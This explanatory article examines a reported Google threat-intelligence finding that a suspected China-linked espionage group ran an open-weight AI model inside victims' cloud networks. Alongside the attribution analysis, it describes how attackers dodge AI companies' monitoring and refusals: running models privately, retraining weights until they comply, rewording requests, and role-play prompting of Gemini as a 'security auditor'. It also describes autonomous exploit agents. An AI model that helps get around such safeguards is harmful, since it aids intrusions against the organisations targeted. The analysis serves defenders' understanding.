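# Chinese espionage groups running AI inside compromised networks: Google's September 2026 report

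## What did Google report, and which terms are needed to follow it?

On 8 September 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), Google's team that tracks state and criminal hackers, reported that a Chinese espionage group appeared to be running an AI model inside its victims' networks. GTIG suspects that the group, which it calls UNC6508, broke into organisations' cloud environments (computing power and storage rented from a provider) and installed a model that anyone can download. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, writes that this let the intruders use computers they did not own and avoid some of the monitoring that comes with a commercial AI service. UNC6508 has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. Ticong does not say whose clouds held the model.

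Google published the finding in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy". The report belongs to a series on how attackers misuse AI, both Google's own Gemini models and other companies' tools, and followed a May 2026 edition. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), it covers the second quarter, April to June. Some outlets call it the third-quarter report because it was published in that quarter.

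GTIG described other cases in the same report, and press accounts often conflate them. UNC6508's model ran in victims' cloud environments that the group had already broken into. Other espionage groups linked to China were trying to build software that would carry out parts of an intrusion by itself, though according to SiliconANGLE, one of them did not get beyond the attempt. In a live attack, AI agents stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours, but GTIG suspects that the person behind them was motivated by money.

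### Where the evidence comes from

GTIG grew out of Google's Threat Analysis Group and Mandiant, which used to keep separate records. Mandiant is Google's incident response business, which organisations call in after a breach. According to CyberInsider, the September report draws on Mandiant's investigations, Google's wider tracking of attackers, and activity that Google detected on its own platforms. The tracking sometimes turns up a server that the attackers have left open to the internet.

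Misuse of Gemini is the easiest of these for Google to see, because the requests arrive on Google's machines. In the May edition, Google described how a group called UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor so that it would help find flaws in software. Such requests are good evidence of what an attacker wanted but much weaker evidence of what came of it, since Google may never learn whether the attacker used the answer against anyone. They also leave out whatever the attacker asked other providers' models. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that one group linked to China put its questions to several models.

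A model running on a victim's machine sends nothing to Gemini, so GTIG's knowledge of UNC6508's model must come mainly from other evidence, presumably traces in the cloud environments where it ran.

Breach investigators work with traces of that kind. They read the victim's logs and recover files the intruder left behind to reconstruct the order of events, which can establish that an attack took place and how far it went. The cases they see are a skewed sample, though, because they come from organisations that noticed a breach and asked for help. By Ticong's account, some of UNC6508's earlier intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year. The logs also don't show who was responsible, so investigators infer this by comparing tools, servers and targets with those of earlier cases.

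GTIG found an exposed server running a reconnaissance system called "Recon". According to CyberInsider, it held instruction files for AI agents, a memory folder, and a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. An exposed server shows how an attacker's tool works and what it has collected, but it may reveal very little about the owner. GTIG found another exposed server later in the year and concluded that its operators spoke Russian. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, notes that this conclusion rested on comments in the code. Such comments can be false clues or can be copied along with someone else's code.

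Google also sells protection against the attacks that GTIG describes. When the next edition came out in November, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presented the findings together with the company's Gemini-based defence product. The incidents may be exactly as described, but the headlines are partly marketing and worth checking against the more careful text below them.

### The stages of an intrusion

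An attacker who wants a university's research files starts with reconnaissance, which means learning what computers the university has and what software they run. A common method is port scanning, in which a program tries the numbered connection points on each machine and records which ones respond. Using those responses to work out what software is running at each point is called service parsing, a term GTIG uses in describing one Chinese project.

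The next step is initial access, when the intruder breaks in. The intruder may trick an employee into giving up a password (phishing), use a password stolen elsewhere, or run an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so there is no patch to fix it. An n-day is a flaw that the maker has already patched, but attackers can still use it against organisations that have not installed the patch. Zero-days usually take much more work to find, because the patch for an n-day shows attackers roughly where to look.

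Post-exploitation is everything an intruder does after breaking in. The intruder explores the network, collects more credentials, moves from the first machine to others (lateral movement), and sets up a way back in that will survive a password change or a software upgrade. The last step is usually exfiltration, copying the data out. Throughout, the intruder needs a command-and-control server to send instructions to the machines under their control. Spies tend to stretch these stages over months because an espionage operation is more valuable the longer it goes unnoticed, while extortionists have less reason to wait.

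An intruder can install a model in a cloud environment only after getting in, so GTIG's finding about UNC6508 concerns post-exploitation. It does not show that the model had any part in the break-in.

### Models, agents and frameworks

One small job that shows how these differ is finding out which of a university's forty servers run out-of-date software. An intruder would use the list to choose a way in, and the university's security staff would use it to decide what to patch.

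A model is a trained program that takes in text and returns text. Suppose a person collects the version numbers of the software on forty servers, pastes them into a chatbot, and gets back the names of seven servers that need updating. The person does the collecting and any follow-up work. If the model is commercial, the question and the list go to the computers of the company that runs it, and that company can keep a record, refuse to answer, or close the account.

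The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), the numbers that determine its behavior, so anyone with a suitable computer can download and run it. The person pastes in the same list and may get the same seven names, but nothing leaves the machine and the developer has no account to close. Many businesses and universities run models this way for privacy or to save money. An open-weight model need not be better at hacking than a commercial one to be useful to a spy, because the developer can't watch how it is used. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes UNC6508 as choosing a local model over a commercial one, which keeps its use out of sight of the companies that provide AI models.

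An agent is a model that somebody has connected to tools and given a goal. For example, a person can type "find the servers with outdated software", give the model access to a scanner, and leave it to collect the information. The agent runs a scan, reads the output, finds that three of the forty servers did not respond, tries those three another way, and stops when it has an answer for all forty. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) distinguishes this from how attackers have used models for years, which was to ask for code or a phishing message and then use it themselves. Some have recently begun to give a model an objective and the tools to pursue it.

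The agent framework is the software around the model. In the example, it connects the model to the scanner, records which servers the agent has already checked, and supplies written instructions for handling failed scans. It may also have another agent look up what is wrong with each of the seven outdated servers. A framework can be simple. According to SiliconANGLE, the one used in the six-hour credential theft consisted of an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions, with text files serving as playbooks. Many frameworks work with more than one model, including commercial models and open-weight models running on the same machine.

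One of the Chinese projects in the September report was a framework for a job similar to the one involving the forty servers. Mitchell describes a planned system that would observe a target, reason about it, and carry out discovery tasks such as port scanning.

A group can have one of these without having the others. A model on a victim's machine becomes an agent only when somebody gives it tools and a goal, and a group can spend months on a framework without ever using it against a target. SiliconANGLE writes that UNC6508 kept its "prompting" away from commercial monitoring. That word could describe a person typing questions or a framework sending them automatically, so it doesn't show whether UNC6508 was using agents.

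### What the names commit an analyst to

"UNC" is short for "uncategorized". Early in an investigation, GTIG gives an UNC number to a cluster of activity, meaning a set of intrusions that seem to share an operator. The number doesn't indicate nationality. In the September report, UNC6508 is a group linked to China, UNC5792 is based in Russia, and UNC6780 is a criminal group better known as TeamPCP.

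GTIG gives proper names to the clusters it understands better. Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), published on 24 July, introduced a new system of two-word names for them. The first word is particular to the group, and the second gives its origin or type: Castle for China, Ion for Iran, Neptune for North Korea, Relic for Russia and Comet for criminals. TEMP.Hex became Basin Castle, and UNC2814, which had asked Gemini to play a security auditor, became Dark Castle. Google is renaming groups gradually, starting with several dozen of the most active. UNC6508 was not on the list of new names that Google added on 30 July, and it still had its number in September.

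Google cautioned that groups tracked by different companies rarely match one to one, because no two organisations see the same threat activity. A Castle may overlap with a group named by another security firm without being the same set of people.

GTIG usually uses "China-nexus" or "PRC-nexus" for groups that its analysts judge to be connected with China in some way. The connection might be through an intelligence agency, a military unit or a private contractor, and the term does not specify which. It also does not imply that anyone in the Chinese government ordered a particular intrusion.

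"Suspected" can qualify a group's link to China or its link to a particular activity, and an analyst can be surer of one than of the other. The Hacker News calls UNC6508 a China-nexus group without qualification, but says it is suspected of compromising clouds to run a model there. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* omits the doubt, saying that UNC6508 "carried out a major intrusion campaign against US medical facilities" and used compromised clouds to host a model. This wording also makes the group's older espionage campaign and the newly reported model sound like a single operation.

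### What GTIG had not seen by September

Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, reports that Google's researchers called the shift towards agents incremental, with attackers adding AI to methods they already used. A few weeks later, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide to defending against attack frameworks, gave a similarly restrained summary of the September finding, saying that "forward leaning" attackers were beginning to move from prompting to agents.

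Some of the September report's language was bolder than that, including a passage quoted by Gizmodo about "highly autonomous systems" that make decisions "without the need for human oversight". The two descriptions are compatible if one refers to a whole attack and the other to only part of it. In the six-hour theft, the agents fixed their own errors and rotated their internet addresses without human direction, but the attacker had first broken into the cloud and assembled the framework.

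The outlets differ on what GTIG said it had not observed. CyberInsider reports that GTIG had not seen anyone use a pipeline that both discovers and exploits a zero-day against a real target without human help at any stage. SiliconANGLE and eSecurity Planet report more broadly that GTIG had seen no fully autonomous attack of any kind.

Ten weeks later, the next edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 16 November, described a framework called exploit_agent. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, drafts an exploit for the flaw the patch reveals, and runs the exploit automatically. Otto reports that Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack in which AI handled every stage without human involvement.

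The broader version of the September statement is therefore out of date. The narrower version has held up better, because exploit_agent works on n-days and neither Riley nor Otto reports an autonomous pipeline that finds zero-days. The Russian speakers with the exposed server operated exploit_agent, and Google has not tied them to any group or state.

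## Who is UNC6508, and how sure is the link to China?

GTIG first publicly described UNC6508 on 15 June 2026, about three months before it reported the AI model. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes a spying campaign against medical research organisations in the United States and Canada that had begun by September 2023. It does not mention the group using AI. Most of the public evidence that UNC6508 is Chinese comes from this older campaign.

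### From a survey server to the email system

The intruders started with REDCap (Research Electronic Data Capture), software that hospitals and universities use to build online surveys and databases for medical studies. A drug trial team might use it to record each participant's symptoms. The servers UNC6508 attacked were reachable from the internet, as survey servers often have to be.

Whitsell and colleagues describe one intrusion in detail, at an unnamed North American medical research university. UNC6508 got into the university's REDCap server in September 2023, but GTIG could not confirm how. GTIG did see the group probing several organisations' servers for old versions of REDCap, which administrators can leave running beside the current one. These old versions still have the flaws that later versions fixed. OffSeq's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North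 America* presents them as the way in, which is plausible, but GTIG did not confirm it.

Once on the server, the group looked for passwords to the server's database and left a small program that let the group return and upload files. Three months later it installed INFINITERED, malware written specifically for REDCap and placed inside REDCap's own files. Whenever a researcher logged in, INFINITERED saved the username and password, encrypted them, and hid them in a database table that REDCap already used for its own records. It also checked every page request for a hidden signal, which the group could use to run commands and move files in what looked like ordinary web traffic.

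An upgrade would normally remove such malware because it replaces the program's files with clean ones. But INFINITERED had altered the part of REDCap that carries out upgrades, so REDCap copied the malware into each new version it installed.

The malware kept collecting passwords for more than a year. Some of these passwords also worked outside REDCap, and the group used them to get into an administrator account on the university's wider network. The group could then read people's email without malware. Many email systems let an administrator create "content compliance rules", which act automatically on messages containing certain words or patterns. A hospital might use one to stop staff from emailing patient record numbers to outsiders.

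UNC6508 created an email rule called "Patroit", apparently a misspelling of "Patriot". When a user sent or received a message that matched the rule, the email system sent a blind copy to a Gmail account the group controlled. Neither the sender nor the recipient could tell. Such rules apply by default to every user in an organisational unit, so the group didn't have to break into mailboxes one at a time. Whitsell and colleagues write that they had not seen a group linked to China steal data this way before.

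GTIG saw activity at the university until November 2025, 26 months after the break-in, but it is less clear how long the intruders went unnoticed. GTIG says "over a year". *A hidden hand in the research lab*, by UT Austin RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas, gives the same start and end dates but reports "more than 14 months" of undetected access. Somebody may have noticed the group well before it stopped, which could explain the difference. According to OffSeq, Google has tracked UNC6508 since early 2025, roughly a year and a half after the first known intrusion. If so, the group was still active in at least one network months after Google began tracking it, perhaps because Google had not yet found that victim.

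Google disabled the Gmail account upon discovery, which cut off the copied messages. It also disrupted other infrastructure used by the group, though Whitsell and colleagues give few details and no date. Google and Mandiant notified the organisations where Google had found the malware and offered to help them clean up.

### Whom the group targeted and what it wanted

GTIG found INFINITERED at multiple organisations in the two countries but named none of them. The targets included hospitals and other clinical providers, academic medical centres, military health institutions, professional advocacy groups and health regulators. These organisations' work ranged from molecular research and drug trials to public health policy and the medical side of military readiness. Together they employ thousands of people and have research budgets in the billions of dollars. GTIG documents the email rule only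 at the university, so it isn't clear whether the group read email anywhere else.

The rule is still the best evidence of what the group was after. It contained nearly 150 keywords and search terms, according to the Reuters report *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (Vicens, 2026). Some were the phone numbers and email addresses of particular people. The rest covered military strategy, geopolitics, advanced technology and medical research. GTIG infers that a person maintained the list by hand because several terms were misspelled.

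Most of the terms concerned defence and technology, which is odd for a rule in a medical university's email system. Whitsell and colleagues think UNC6508 may have victims outside medicine that GTIG has not identified. UNC6508 may also have written one list to use wherever it got in. Whitsell told Cybersecurity Dive that the group wanted information on American defence strategy and on "autonomous defense and uncrewed vehicle systems". The June post also lists Indo-Pacific command operations, offensive hacking programmes and artificial intelligence. In Ticong's account of the September report, the interest in AI extended to proprietary research.

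Google has published the subjects the rule searched for but not the messages it caught. A search term about AI could have matched an email containing the design of an unreleased model or an invitation to a seminar. The group looked for AI research and copied email, but there is no public evidence that it obtained any AI research of value.

The medical terms on the list included chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral disease. An outbreak of it began in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in July 2025. If the outbreak is why the term was added, somebody was still editing the list in the second half of 2025, near the end of the activity that GTIG saw.

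### What ties the group to China

In the June post, Whitsell and colleagues express high confidence that the activity they describe belongs to UNC6508. They base this on overlapping infrastructure between campaigns, the repeated use of INFINITERED on REDCap servers, and the focus on medical research and defence. Their judgement is that the same people carried out all the intrusions, which doesn't establish which country those people work for.

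GTIG gives no confidence level for the link to China. It calls UNC6508 "PRC-nexus" throughout and judges that the group's priorities fit those of earlier Chinese state espionage. Luke McNamara, GTIG's deputy chief analyst, told Vicens that the group's methods broadly matched many years of Chinese-linked hacking aimed at information the Chinese government would probably want.

The search terms are the strongest part of this case. Criminals can make money from stolen medical data, but they have less use than a government would for a continuous feed of email about military strategy in the Indo-Pacific. China has an obvious interest in what American forces plan to do in that region, but so do other governments, including Russia's and North Korea's. The search term "chikungunya" points slightly more toward China, since an outbreak in Guangdong would give Chinese officials a reason to want foreign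 research on the disease. But chikungunya is a problem in many tropical countries, and one word on a list of nearly 150 is weak evidence.

The group's methods are weaker evidence. UNC6508 sent its traffic through an "obfuscation network", a mix of hacked routers, rented servers and home internet connections that hides where an operator really is. Chinese-linked groups now do this often, according to Whitsell and colleagues, but other groups can do it too. Every IP address that UNC6508 used to log in to the administrator and Gmail accounts was in the United States, so the addresses give no hint of where the operators were. As a further precaution, the group had obtained the Gmail account from a service that creates accounts in bulk. The email rule doesn't point to China either, since GTIG had not seen a Chinese group use one before.

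The infrastructure and the malware mainly connect UNC6508's intrusions to one another. A custom tool that only one group uses helps analysts recognise the group's next victim, but it is little help in finding out who the group works for. GTIG does not report that an established Chinese group had previously used any of the servers or any of INFINITERED's code. That would have been much better evidence, because it would have linked UNC6508 to people whom analysts had already traced to China by other means.

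Google may well have evidence that it hasn't published. It runs Gmail, for example, so it could see how the group used its account. Security companies often hold such details back so that attackers don't learn how they were caught. The public evidence makes the link to China likely, mostly because of what the group was searching for. It doesn't indicate who in China the group would be working for.

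### Has anyone else confirmed it?

No government appears to have publicly blamed China for the REDCap campaign, and no other security company appears to have published its own investigation. Many outlets and security centres, including UT Austin RSOC, have written about the campaign, but they repeat Google's findings and so add no independent evidence.

Google published technical details that let any organisation check its REDCap servers for INFINITERED. A match would confirm that the malware exists and that GTIG described it correctly, but would not show who was behind it. Because Google has not named the victims, reporters can't easily ask them what they found. REDCap did not respond when Vicens asked for comment.

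The US Justice Department directly accused the Chinese state in another hacking case in August 2026. With a court's authorisation, the department and the FBI seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, which they said a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY had created and operated. Columbia Gorge News lists NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the Federal Reserve and the Senate among the targets. Nobody has publicly connected QTFY with UNC6508. UNC6508's link to China rests only on Google's judgement, though Google has an unusually good view of the evidence.

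### China's response

The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond when Vicens asked about the campaign in June. After the September report, it rejected the hacking allegations, according to Morris's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*, which summarises an NBC News story. Morris does not quote the embassy, but adds that Beijing generally denies such accusations and says it opposes hacking.

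Chinese officials have said similar things about other cases. When Google disrupted UNC2814, the group now called Dark Castle, KSL's *Google disrupts Chinese-linked hackers that attacked 53 groups globally* quoted the embassy spokesperson Liu Pengyu, who called cyber security "a common challenge faced by all countries" and urged dialogue. The response to the QTFY seizures was angrier. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused the United States of "slinging mud" and called it the world's largest "hacking empire".

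Beijing would presumably deny involvement whether or not UNC6508 worked for it, so the denial is hardly evidence either way. Lin also complained that the American statement about QTFY "lacks evidence". The same complaint would be partly fair if made about Google's account of UNC6508, because outsiders can examine the malware and read the categories of search terms but can't check whatever else led GTIG to conclude that the group was Chinese.

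### Did UNC6508 install the AI model?

GTIG only suspects that UNC6508 installed the open-weight model. This judgement is separate from the link to China, and the public evidence for it is thinner. For the REDCap campaign, GTIG could point to the same custom malware on multiple servers. Ticong notes that UNC6508 is interested in AI but does not otherwise explain what connects the group to the model. Wanting to steal AI research does not make a group especially likely to have installed a model in someone's cloud, since many kinds of attackers have uses for one. UNC6508 did have some experience with cloud servers, as INFINITERED took extra steps to survive on those hosted by Amazon. That experience makes the suspicion a little more plausible, but many other groups can work in clouds too.

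The dates also leave a gap, because the June post follows the group only to November 2025 and the September report covers April to June 2026. If the model was running in those months and UNC6508 had put it there, the group was still active at least four months after the last activity in the June post. It may have kept some of its old access or broken in somewhere new. Ticong does not say whether any of the clouds belonged to organisations where GTIG had found INFINITERED.

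Like ITPro, Gizmodo and Morris leave out GTIG's doubt about who installed the model. Gizmodo writes that the group "has been observed" using a model in its targets' clouds, and Morris also presents Google as having observed a China-linked group installing one. GTIG may have observed the model, but it only suspects that the group put it there.

Doubt about UNC6508's link to China adds to doubt about whether it installed the model. Suppose a reader thinks it 90% likely that UNC6508 is linked to China and 70% likely that it installed the model. (These numbers are invented, as Google gives none.) If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. The chance that some Chinese group installed the model is a bit higher, because another Chinese group might have done it if UNC6508 didn't.

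## What did UNC6508 run inside its victims' clouds, and why does that make it harder to detect?

GTIG suspects that UNC6508 installed open-weight AI in cloud environments it had broken into. In press accounts, Ticong describes one model, while SiliconANGLE writes of "open-weight models". Both mention more than one cloud environment, so the group may have copied the same model to several places or tried different ones.

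The arrangement gave the group free computing power without outside monitoring. Morris points out that it also let the group avoid the safeguards of commercial services, which may refuse to write malware, for example. An open-weight model may refuse too, since many developers train their models to turn down harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it complies, or keep rewording a request without risking an account ban.

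These are reasons for wanting a private model, but no account says what UNC6508 used it for. An intruder could use one to translate stolen documents, pick out the interesting ones, write scripts or explain an unfamiliar error message.

GTIG's own most informative statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*, is that UNC6508 "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools", including running open models locally, and is also looking into vulnerabilities in AI models. This sounds like a group that is still learning. "Locally" usually means on a machine the user controls, which could be a victim's or the group's own.

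The sentence also doesn't explain how GTIG knows what the group has been researching. UNC6508 may have asked Gemini some of its questions about setting up an unmonitored AI service, which would have let Google see them, but Gizmodo doesn't say so.

### Was the model an agent?

No detailed account of the deployment describes the model as acting as an agent. Ticong calls the model's activity a "workload", which is as ambiguous as SiliconANGLE's "prompting".

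News Radio 570 WWNC's *Chinese Hackers Use AI On Stolen Networks To Speed Up Attacks* (2026) seems to combine UNC6508's model with the agents in GTIG's other cases when it describes Chinese hackers "using AI agents on stolen networks to automate cyberattacks". The mistake is easy to make, because Google's report was mostly about the move towards agents. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) opens with the models on breached clouds and goes straight on to groups that are automating several stages of an attack, so a hurried reader could confuse the two.

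The deployment may be a small part of Google's report. SiliconANGLE covers it in half a sentence. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) recounts UNC6508's earlier espionage campaign but doesn't mention the model.

An agent would be more worrying than a chat window because it could work while the operators slept. If UNC6508 had only a chat window, the model could speed up the work, but somebody had to read each answer and act on it. Investigators could tell which the group had from files on the machine, such as written instructions like those on the exposed Recon server. Nobody has reported such files in UNC6508's case, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't exist, because people have reported so little about the deployment.

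### Three places to run a model

Attackers can use a commercial AI service, run a model on their own servers, or run one on a victim's servers.

A commercial AI service is the easiest to use and often gives the best answers, but the company that runs it can monitor its use. Payments also leave a trail investigators can follow, as the security firm Intezer points out in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*. ("Inference" means running a trained model to get answers.) Google disables accounts and projects it links to attackers, according to SecurityWeek, and tries to make its models harder to misuse.

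Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own servers can keep their prompts private, but the model may be less capable than commercial ones. Dartmouth College, which runs such models for its researchers, tells them that commercial models may still have specialised abilities that the local ones lack.

The table compares these two options with a model in a victim's cloud.

| | Commercial AI service | Attacker's own servers | Victim's cloud |
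|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The attacker, or the owner of an account the attacker has stolen | The attacker | The victim |
| Who else can see the prompts? | The AI company | Normally nobody, though a company renting out the server might be able to inspect it | The victim, if it finds the machine and the software has saved the prompts |
| Who can cut off access? | The AI company | The company renting out the server, or police who seize it | The victim or its cloud provider |
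| What traces remain, and where? | Prompts, account details and payment records at the AI company | Model files and perhaps prompts on the server; rental and payment records at the company that owns it; any connections to the server in the victim's logs | Model files, new machines, computing use and charges in the victim's cloud account; sign-ins in its logs |

Because the model's weights are open, UNC6508 could have avoided AI companies' monitoring just as well by running it on its own computers. Avoiding that monitoring therefore doesn't explain why the group used a victim's cloud.

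The obvious reason to use a victim's cloud is to save money, and Ticong and Gizmodo both mention the use of other people's computing power. The savings would matter more to a small contractor than to a well-funded intelligence agency, and nobody has established which of these UNC6508 resembles. The group also doesn't have to rent a server, so there is no hosting company or payment record for investigators to find.

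A third possible reason is that the model would be close to the stolen data. Suppose an intruder has access to 10,000 emails and wants the hundred that discuss a particular weapons programme. To use a model elsewhere, the intruder would have to copy all 10,000 out of the network, and security staff look for large outgoing transfers. A model inside the victim's cloud could read the emails there, so the intruder would need to copy out only the hundred. UNC6508's "Patroit" email rule already did a cruder version of this filtering, but a model could also find relevant emails that contained none of the expected words. No account describes UNC6508 using its model this way, however.

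### How much computing power does a model need?

Nobody has published the size of UNC6508's model, so this example assumes one with 70 billion parameters, a medium size for an open-weight model. The computer has to hold all the parameters in memory while the model runs, and the amount of memory needed depends on how precisely it stores each one.

At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for publishing models, each parameter takes 2 bytes (a byte is 8 bits):

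70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB.

Users can shrink a model by rounding its parameters, a process called quantization. At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte:

70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35 billion bytes, or 35 GB.

The rounding usually makes the answers slightly worse, but the model needs only a quarter of the memory.

To run at a useful speed, a model of this size should have its parameters in the memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. A typical laptop's GPU has far too little memory for either version. Many data-centre GPUs have 80 GB each, so the 16-bit version needs two and the 4-bit version fits on one.

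The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. One widely used design of this size uses about a third of a megabyte per token (a word or part of a word), so a 30,000-token document would take up about 10 GB. That brings the total to 150 GB for the 16-bit version, which just fits on two 80 GB GPUs, or 45 GB for the 4-bit version, which fits easily on one.

If a cloud provider charges $3 an hour for each GPU, running one continuously for a 30-day month costs $2,160, and running two costs $4,320. For a university that spends $300,000 a month on cloud computing, those are increases of 0.7% and 1.4%, which are probably smaller than the bill's normal monthly variation. A clinic that spends $5,000 a month would see its bill rise by 43% or 86%, and somebody would almost certainly ask why.

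An intruder could also run the model for much less than a month. At 2,000 tokens a second, a plausible speed for one such GPU, the model could process 10,000 emails of 500 tokens each in about 42 minutes. At $3 an hour, that would cost the victim about $2.

An unauthorised AI workload is also easier to overlook in a research organisation because, as Ticong points out, research environments already use a lot of computing power. Researchers start large jobs at odd hours and sometimes forget to shut machines down when a project ends. The person who pays the cloud bill may not know what many of the projects are for.

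Even the software might not look strange. Florida State University, for example, runs open models on its own hardware and offers its researchers several tools for using them, including the popular programs Ollama and vLLM. An administrator at a university like this who found an open-weight model on one of its machines would naturally guess that a graduate student had put it there.

### LLMjacking and the exposed GitHub token

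Attackers commonly steal computing power to run AI. In May 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for using stolen cloud credentials to run paid AI services at the victim's expense. (LLM stands for "large language model", the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Sysdig calculated at the time that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day. By 2025, middlemen were selling access to stolen AI services on a black market.

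Mitchell reports that the average marketplace price of stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, and that demand grew for access to Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) describes cases in which Mandiant found that victims had lost "hundreds of thousands" to fraudulent cloud bills.

Google's September report included a case of this kind that is easy to confuse with UNC6508's. It happened in April, according to SiliconANGLE, and began with an exposed access token for GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. An access token is a string of characters that lets a program sign in as the token's owner, and programmers sometimes leave one in a file that outsiders can read. Many organisations let GitHub send new code to their cloud automatically, so an intruder with a token can sometimes get into the cloud too. None of the accounts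 explains how that happened in this case.

Once inside, Mitchell writes, the intruder turned on the cloud's AI services for businesses and set up tools for accessing AI models. The intruder also started new machines and asked for a higher GPU quota, the limit a cloud provider sets on how many GPUs each customer can use. The request suggests that the intruder wanted to run a lot of AI for a long time. It was also risky, because it could have led someone at the cloud provider or the victim to look at the account.

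None of the accounts names the attacker or reports a link to China. Mitchell refers to "a threat actor", while SiliconANGLE distinguishes the attacker from UNC6508 by writing "another attacker". Morris, in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, calls the case LLMjacking and presents it as a way for attackers to get AI they find too expensive to buy.

UNC6508's deployment counts as LLMjacking if the term covers any use of stolen access to run AI at a victim's expense. It doesn't meet Sysdig's original definition, because UNC6508 brought its own model and didn't need the victim to have a paid AI service.

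When an intruder uses an AI service in a victim's cloud, the provider processes every prompt and may check them for abuse, although the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. When an intruder runs an open-weight model on a rented machine, the prompts don't go through an AI service, so AI companies can't see them. The GitHub intruder had both AI services and GPU machines, so some of that activity may have been as hidden from AI companies as UNC6508's was.

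The costs could also be very different. Sysdig's worst case of $46,000 a day is more than 600 times the $72 a day that one GPU costs in the example above. Someone reselling stolen AI has a reason to use as much as possible before the victim notices, but a few spies might need only one or two GPUs and would want their access to last.

Many intruders are interested in their victims' AI systems, so an unexplained model in a cloud isn't in itself a sign of espionage. Microsoft (2026) described attacks on three kinds of AI system in which the intruders tried to steal credentials, keep their access and make money from the computing power. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, found in its *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* that attackers increasingly abuse victims' cloud AI services for profit, but also as a step in a larger intrusion. An investigator who found only a GPU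 machine running an open-weight model would have trouble telling which motive was behind it. GTIG presumably had other evidence pointing to UNC6508.

### Would the victim notice?

International Business Times writes that running models on breached clouds makes the hackers' activity harder to detect. This is clearly true of detection by AI companies. Google could disable the assets of another Chinese group that asked Gemini to help design an attack framework, but it can't disable an open-weight model running on somebody else's machine.

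Victims also lose a possible source of warning. An AI company sees requests from a very large number of accounts, so it can notice when several accounts send similar questions about the same kind of target, and it can warn an organisation that hasn't noticed anything wrong. When the model runs in the victim's cloud, detection depends more heavily on the victim's own security, as Ticong notes.

However, running a model also gives the victim another way to detect the intrusion. UNC6508's email rule needed no new machine and hardly any computing power. A large model involves a file of tens of gigabytes and a machine with an expensive chip, which the cloud provider usually bills for whenever it is on, even when nobody is using the model. The machine will appear in the victim's list of cloud resources and on its next bill. An administrator who investigates might discover the rest of the intrusion,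 and the group could lose access it had spent years building.

If UNC6508 had used a chatbot from its own office, the victim would have had no new machine to find. This is a serious objection to the idea that running the model inside the victim's cloud made the group stealthier.

The group could reduce the risk by running the model for an hour and then shutting the machine down, or by using a GPU that the victim had already rented, which might not change the bill at all. It could also choose a smaller model. One with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB at 4 bits and can run slowly on an ordinary server with no GPU, so it would be much harder to spot than a 70-billion-parameter model, but also less capable. A trillion-parameter model, about the size of some of the largest open-weight ones, needs 500 GB at 4 bits, or at least seven 80 GB GPUs, and most organisations would notice that before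 long.

The victim could also notice the machine but mistake it for a forgotten experiment. An administrator might then delete it without disabling the passwords the intruder had stolen. Ticong advises research organisations to treat unusual cloud activity as a possible security issue, not only a cost problem.

The cloud provider might also notice. Cloud companies already look for intruders who use customers' machines to mine cryptocurrency, which takes a lot of computing power too. But a hospital has several good reasons to run an AI model and none to mine cryptocurrency, so high GPU use alone is much weaker evidence of an intruder than mining would be.

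The arrangement probably suits an intruder whose victim spends heavily on computing and monitors it loosely, as many research organisations do. At a small organisation, or one that checks every new machine, it could easily expose the intruder. The public evidence doesn't show which kind of organisation UNC6508 chose. GTIG did learn about the deployment, so the group left some evidence, but GTIG might have taken a week or a year to find it.

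### What is missing from the published account

The coverage of Google's report leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge how serious the deployment was:

- the name, developer and size of the model
- how many organisations were affected, who they were and which cloud providers they used
- when the group installed the model and how long it ran (the report covers April to June 2026, but the installation could have been earlier)
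- what the group asked the model to do, and whether it had access to any tools
- whether the group got anything useful from it
- how GTIG found the model and what connected it to UNC6508

Knowing the model's size would help most in judging how hard it was to detect, for the reasons above. The name would give a rough idea of what the model could do but little about who was using it, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese and people all over the world download them.

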